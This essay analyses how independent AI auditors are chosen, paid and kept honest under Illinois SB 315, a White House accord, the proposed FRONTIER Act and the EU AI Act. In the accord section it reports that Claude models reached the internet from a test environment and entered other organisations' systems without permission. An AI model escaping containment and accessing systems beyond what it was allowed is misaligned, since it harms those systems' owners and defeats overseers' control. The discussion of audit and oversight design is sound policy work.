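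Public money also replaces commercial pressure with political pressure. A government may want a developer to build data centres in the country, may use the developer's models in its army, or may want to show that foreign models are worse. Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors who are free from political as well as commercial influence, and a public institute can't promise that merely by charging no fee. Fixed terms for its director, a budget set several years ahead and the right to publish without a minister's approval would make pressure harder to apply.

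Gujarat's experience is a reason not to assume that the state will do better. The High Court introduced private auditors there in 1996 because people believed government inspections had failed. With the regulator's help, the later trial improved the private audits by changing who controlled them.

A similar division of work is possible for AI. A public body could write the criteria, assign private evaluators, pay them from a compulsory levy and repeat some of their tests. If it can do only ten full reviews a year, it might use half of that capacity on the most dangerous models and the rest on checking samples from 40 or 50 private reviews. The public body would need enough technical staff to recognise a poor test, or the private evaluators would end up writing the criteria for it.

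An outside reviewer should avoid judging its own advice. If the team that helped a developer fix a model's weaknesses later decides whether the safeguards are adequate, it is reviewing its own work. An institute with enough staff could give the two jobs to separate teams, and a small one could ask a partner abroad to make the final assessment.

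## What do laws and agreements now require of AI auditors?

Illinois will require large AI developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a tougher review, in which a government-licensed body judges whether the biggest developers' safeguards are good enough. In all three cases, the developer picks its own reviewer.

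The table compares these texts with the EU AI Act's rules for notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some high-risk AI systems.

| Text | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who writes the criteria | Financial-interest rule | Limits on other services | Who sees the full report | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer, in its framework | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; no pay tied to results | None beyond the financial-interest rule | At least the developer; the public gets a redacted copy | Civil penalties | Law; audits start in 2028 |
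| White House accord | Company | Company | The companies, alone and in joint meetings | None, but the auditor must be "independent" | None | A committee of the company's board | None | Signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer | Developer, within government minimums | Same as Illinois | None, but the auditor must report its conflicts | Developer and the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Proposed in July 2026 |
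| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | Not specified; presumably the developer | The IVO, with government approval | IVO must show "independence" from the AI industry | Left to regulations | Developer and the Commerce Department | Same for developers; an IVO can lose its licence | Proposed in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Provider | Provider | EU law and technical standards | Independence from the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system | No consultancy that could compromise its judgment | Provider; authorities on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Law; high-risk duties not yet in effect |

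### Illinois's two rules about money

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so developers will have published frameworks for a year before anyone has to audit them.

Under the first rule, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor can't own shares in its client, for example. Under the second, the developer can't tie the auditor's pay to the results. If an audit costs $2 million, the developer can't promise another $500,000 for a clean report.

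Both rules are worth having, but neither addresses the auditor's interest in repeat business. An auditor that hopes to repeat the $2 million audit each year for five more years still has $10 million in future fees at stake.

Developers must publish a redacted version of the results, which outsiders can examine. The law sets civil penalties for violations but doesn't give people harmed by them a right to sue.

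### How the accord treats independence

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord on September 29. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord is only two pages long, reports Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It commits each company to four layers of oversight:

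1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as they should.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord describes the auditor, its assessments and the board committee as "independent" but, as Desai pointed out in Fortune, doesn't define the word. The passages quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) contain no rule on shareholdings, fees or other services. They also don't require publication, although one stated aim is to give the public confidence in the technology.

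The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs its monitoring to catch 60 percent of a model's attempts to break into other computers, and the auditor confirms that it catches 60 percent, the company has kept its promise. Because this is a compliance audit, nobody has to assess whether 60 percent is enough.

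Under one part of the accord, companies must ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which gives an auditor something more definite to check. Mascellino connects this requirement to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. An auditor with access to the logs could look for other such cases.

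On December 3 the companies agreed to each hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor should therefore arrive at least a month before the standards are due. That could help if the company asks the auditor to criticize a draft, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own advice.

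Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audits themselves have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and receive its first report in 2028 without missing a deadline. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly.

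Regulators can still sometimes hold a company to its public promises. The Federal Trade Commission was able to act against TRUSTe because the company had promised annual reviews and allegedly skipped many of them. An AI company might face a similar case if it announced that it had an independent auditor but had hired nobody. The case would be harder if the company had hired an auditor that earned most of its income from the company, because the company could argue that the auditor was independent in some ordinary sense of the word.

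The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They left open the possibility that governments will turn the accord into law. If governments do, the standards that the six companies wrote for themselves would be an obvious starting point.

### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, would require large AI developers to undergo an annual compliance audit and very large ones to also undergo an adequacy assessment. A large developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, over the past three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

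Counting development costs catches some companies that a revenue test would miss. A start-up with $60 million in sales and $2 billion in spending would need an audit under the bill, although its revenue is well below the $500 million threshold in the state laws. But the bill covers only companies that meet both its sales and spending conditions, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a dangerous model and sold almost nothing would not be reviewed under either the bill or the state laws.

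The bill sets the same two rules about money for the compliance audit as Illinois does. It also requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, describes any material deviations, lists its own conflicts of interest, and explains how it manages them.

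Developers would have less freedom over the framework than they have now. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Depending on how strict the Under Secretary is, these could rule out very lenient thresholds or only require each developer to set thresholds of its own.

Auditors would be entitled to access all the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The developer could require them to work at its offices and forbid them to take notes or copies. These precautions are sensible for a file on how to get past a model's safeguards, but an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer later disputes.

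The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. The bill is slightly unclear about what the government receives. Under one clause, officials would get a redacted copy, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary the full version of anything they publish with redactions. The second clause probably means the Under Secretary would see the whole audit, but it would be better if the first clause matched it.

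### The adequacy assessment

The bill's second review asks the harder question of whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. It would work as follows:

1. An organisation that wants to be an independent verification organization (IVO) sends the Under Secretary a plan. The plan describes its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and who will do the work.
2. The Under Secretary licenses the applicant after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
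3. Each very large developer retains a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records. The IVO's report must mention any material limits on what it could see.
4. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
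6. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can challenge redactions that seem too broad.

Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time is a good rule, because the developer couldn't suppress a report the government already had. But the bill doesn't stop an IVO from discussing a draft with the developer beforehand, so the regulations would have to cover that.

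An IVO also has duties between reports. If it learns that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must tell the government and the developer within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can order the developer to stop using the model. The assessments include models that a developer uses only internally.

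The bill's definition of "acceptable" is loose. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is likely to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. On a simple reading, the expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. It passes even if another $50 million of safeguards would halve the risk, because the test doesn't require the developer to take every reasonable precaution.

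The estimate of the benefits matters as much as the estimate of the risk. If the benefits in this example were only $90 billion, the model would fail the test. The developer has the best information about future sales and uses of its product, but also the strongest reason to be optimistic about them. Under the definition, benefits to the developer's customers can also offset risks to people who never use the model. The Under Secretary could tighten the test by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

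### What the government's approval adds

IVOs would choose much of what they measure, since each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An organisation could design a test, use it to get a licence and then charge fees to run it. AIUC combines roles in a similar way, but nobody outside AIUC has to approve its standard.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an official who earns nothing from the test has to find it adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks, such as biological weapons, can advise the official. The plan then binds the IVO, which loses its licence if it strays so far from the plan that it can't do its job properly, or if its methods become obsolete. An IVO therefore couldn't quietly relax a test for an important client.

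This sets a minimum, but developers could still shop among the IVOs that meet it. Suppose three IVOs have approved plans, and for the same model they would spend 2,000, 1,000 and 400 hours attacking the safeguards. A developer that wants a quick pass will choose the third, and the other two will be tempted to propose fewer hours when they next update their plans. The Under Secretary could prevent this by rejecting plans with fewer than 1,000 hours, but would first have to know that 400 isn't enough.

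The government would need its own experts to make such decisions. The panels could help, but some of the people best qualified to judge an applicant's plan will work for its competitors or for the developers. The bill leaves the procedures for forming panels to regulations, which should include rules on panelists' conflicts of interest.

"Independence from the artificial intelligence industry" also needs a definition. Only very large developers have to hire an IVO, so the definition can't rule out all income from AI companies. The regulations would have to say whether an applicant may also accept free use of models, employ people who recently left a developer, or take donations from one. The bill requires IVOs to report their funding and revenue, so the Under Secretary would at least know about most of these interests.

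A very strict definition of independence could help developers more than a lax one. The duty to retain an IVO starts only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on a client. If no organisation qualified, no developer would need an assessment, so a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny might argue for standards of independence that nobody could meet.

Auditors could be in short supply. Brundage and colleagues call for rapid growth in the number of audit providers without a loss of quality, but those aims are in tension. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report each year on the number of IVOs, their ability to meet demand and their independence.

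### What an IVO could lose

An IVO's licence would be its most valuable asset. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

An honest report therefore protects the IVO. An IVO that reports a weakness in a developer's security keeps its licence even if thieves exploit that weakness a year later, but one that overlooks the weakness to please the developer loses its licence and can no longer work for any developer. The rule could also encourage an IVO to list every fault it can imagine, so that its report covers whatever goes wrong. A developer that receives 300 recommendations, most of them trivial, may miss the few important ones.

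Revocation can happen before a disaster. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and the wording appears to allow a different IVO to carry it out. This is the bill's nearest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the checks are optional. If the Under Secretary never ordered any, an IVO could submit careless reports for years.

The threat of losing a licence is also less credible when there are few IVOs. If only two existed and one of them assessed four of the largest developers, taking away its licence would leave those developers without an assessor until the other could expand. An official would then be tempted to issue a warning instead.

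The bill removes another deterrent by protecting IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that result from an IVO's willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO knowingly passed an unsafe model that then caused $2 billion in property damage but no injuries, the property owners couldn't sue the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but the fines in this part of the bill apply only to developers. Other laws against lying to the government might still apply.

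The false-pass formula illustrates the difference this makes. Suppose a client is worth $20 million to an IVO in future profits, and a bad report would halve the chance of keeping that client. A false pass is then worth $10 million. If the IVO risked only the loss of its licence, which would cost it $60 million, it would gain from the false pass whenever the chance of exposure was below about 17 percent. If victims could also take $40 million of its other assets, that threshold would fall to 10 percent.

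There is a case for the protection, because an organisation with $50 million can't pay for a $2 billion disaster, and few would apply for a licence if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But liability was by far the most effective remedy in the laboratory market that Dulleck and colleagues studied. One compromise would let victims sue for gross negligence, with damages capped at a fixed multiple of the IVO's annual fees.

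### Should verifiers compete?

The idea of competing private verifiers is older than the FRONTIER Act. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy services from one of these regulators but can choose which. In 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, in which a developer that passes verification gets some protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models. Fathom campaigns for IVOs on similar grounds.

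Supporters of private verifiers argue that governments change rules slowly and can't match AI companies' salaries. Private verifiers could hire the necessary experts and replace a test within weeks if it became too easy. Competition would encourage them to find cheaper ways to detect the same risks. It would also let several methods develop side by side, which helps when nobody knows which one works best.

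The main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient verifier, as issuers of securities could choose a generous credit rating agency. Hadfield and Clark expected this problem and relied on the government to withdraw the licences of regulators that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

That answer works well if the government can measure outcomes. If two private regulators oversee self-driving cars, officials can compare crashes per million miles and revoke the worse one's licence. For catastrophic risks, both regulators will probably have a record of zero catastrophes, even if one of them does no work. The government then has to compare their methods, which takes much of the expertise whose scarcity was the reason for using private regulators. Competition therefore suits the common failures of customer-service agents better than the risks the FRONTIER Act covers.

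In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) draw on auditing in nine other settings to recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need access to the models' internals. They suggest that private auditors could handle more of the work on governance and security, where other industries already have established methods. This would put the government's scarce experts where a lenient auditor could do the most damage.

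California considered a version of the private model in SB 813, a failed bill that Fathom supported. The original bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defense in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That defense would have made certification very valuable to developers that expected lawsuits, and so made lenient certifiers more attractive. The FRONTIER Act instead gives legal protection to the verifier, which leaves the developer with more to lose from a bad assessment.

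Connecticut has chosen an IVO pilot. A small trial could show how much IVOs' assessments differ, though not whether IVOs prevent catastrophes. The state could have two IVOs assess the same system without seeing each other's results. If one passed it and the other found ten serious faults, officials would learn how much a developer could gain by choosing between them.

Congress might override state audit laws. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits, independent verification and incident reports. The summary lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the provision targets. Replacing SB 315 with the federal act would give Illinois an adequacy assessment that SB 315 lacks. But if the Under Secretary wrote weak regulations, no state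 could require a stricter audit of the same risks.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies in Europe

European law relies less on outside assessment than its reputation suggests. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must show that the system meets the legal requirements before selling it, but the route depends on the product:

- For most high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself.
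- For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, a provider that has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards may choose between self-assessment and a notified body. If the standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them, it needs the notified body.
- For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the assessment takes place under those laws. Risky devices usually need a notified body, and simple ones often don't.

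The rule on biometrics gives providers another interest in the standards. Once a standard exists, a company that follows it can avoid the cost and delay of an outside assessment. Its employees may sit on the committee that writes the standard, so they can influence both what the company has to do and whether anyone else checks that it has done it.

Notified bodies face stricter rules on independence than auditors in Illinois. They must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They may not help design or market high-risk AI, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgment. A notified body that breaks these rules can face a large fine, unlike an IVO under the FRONTIER Act.

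But the provider chooses and pays the notified body. This can go wrong, as it did with medical devices. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with unauthorised industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, which PIP had chosen as its notified body, had inspected PIP's quality system for years, on visits it announced in advance, without discovering the fraud.

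The EU AI Act does not require a notified body to assess general-purpose AI models, but the EU's code of practice asks developers of the most capable ones to have qualified independent evaluators test them. The developer chooses the evaluators. It may skip independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers a low fee and a short deadline will find fewer of them.

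### An auditor that also sells advice

Suppose a fictional firm, Calder Assurance, earns $2 million a year for auditing a developer and $3 million for advising the same developer on safety. It owns no shares in the developer, and its audit fee doesn't depend on the result. Calder is still reviewing its own advice, and if it angers the client, it could lose the advisory fee as well as the audit fee.

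| Text | Would it exclude Calder? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Probably not | It doesn't define "independent" |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unclear | A consulting contract may not count as a financial interest |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Unclear | It has the same rule, but Calder would have to report the conflict |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Probably | It requires independence from the AI industry, but regulations would have to define this |
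| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Yes | It bars consultancy that could compromise a notified body's judgment |

The doubt about Illinois is whether fees count as a "financial interest". In everyday language, a firm that earns $3 million a year from a client has a financial interest in it. But if fees counted, the audit fee would count too, and nobody could do the audit. A court might therefore limit the phrase to shares, loans and similar stakes, in which case Calder could keep both contracts.

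If Calder owned even 1 percent of the developer, Illinois and both parts of the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly exclude it as an auditor. The texts are much clearer about shares than about consulting, although a $3 million consulting contract could easily influence Calder more than a small shareholding.

Calder might also move its consultants into a sister company with the same owner. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliated companies when it measures a developer's size, but its ban on financial interests doesn't mention affiliates. A good rule on consulting would have to cover the auditor's whole group of companies.

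Lawmakers could borrow a rule from financial auditing. Since 2002, American law has prohibited auditors of public companies from selling those companies several kinds of consulting. A similar clause in SB 315 or the FRONTIER Act could bar an AI auditor and its affiliates from advising a developer during the audit and for two years before it. Calder would then have to choose between the two contracts and would probably keep the consulting, which pays more, leaving the developer with one fewer auditor to choose from.
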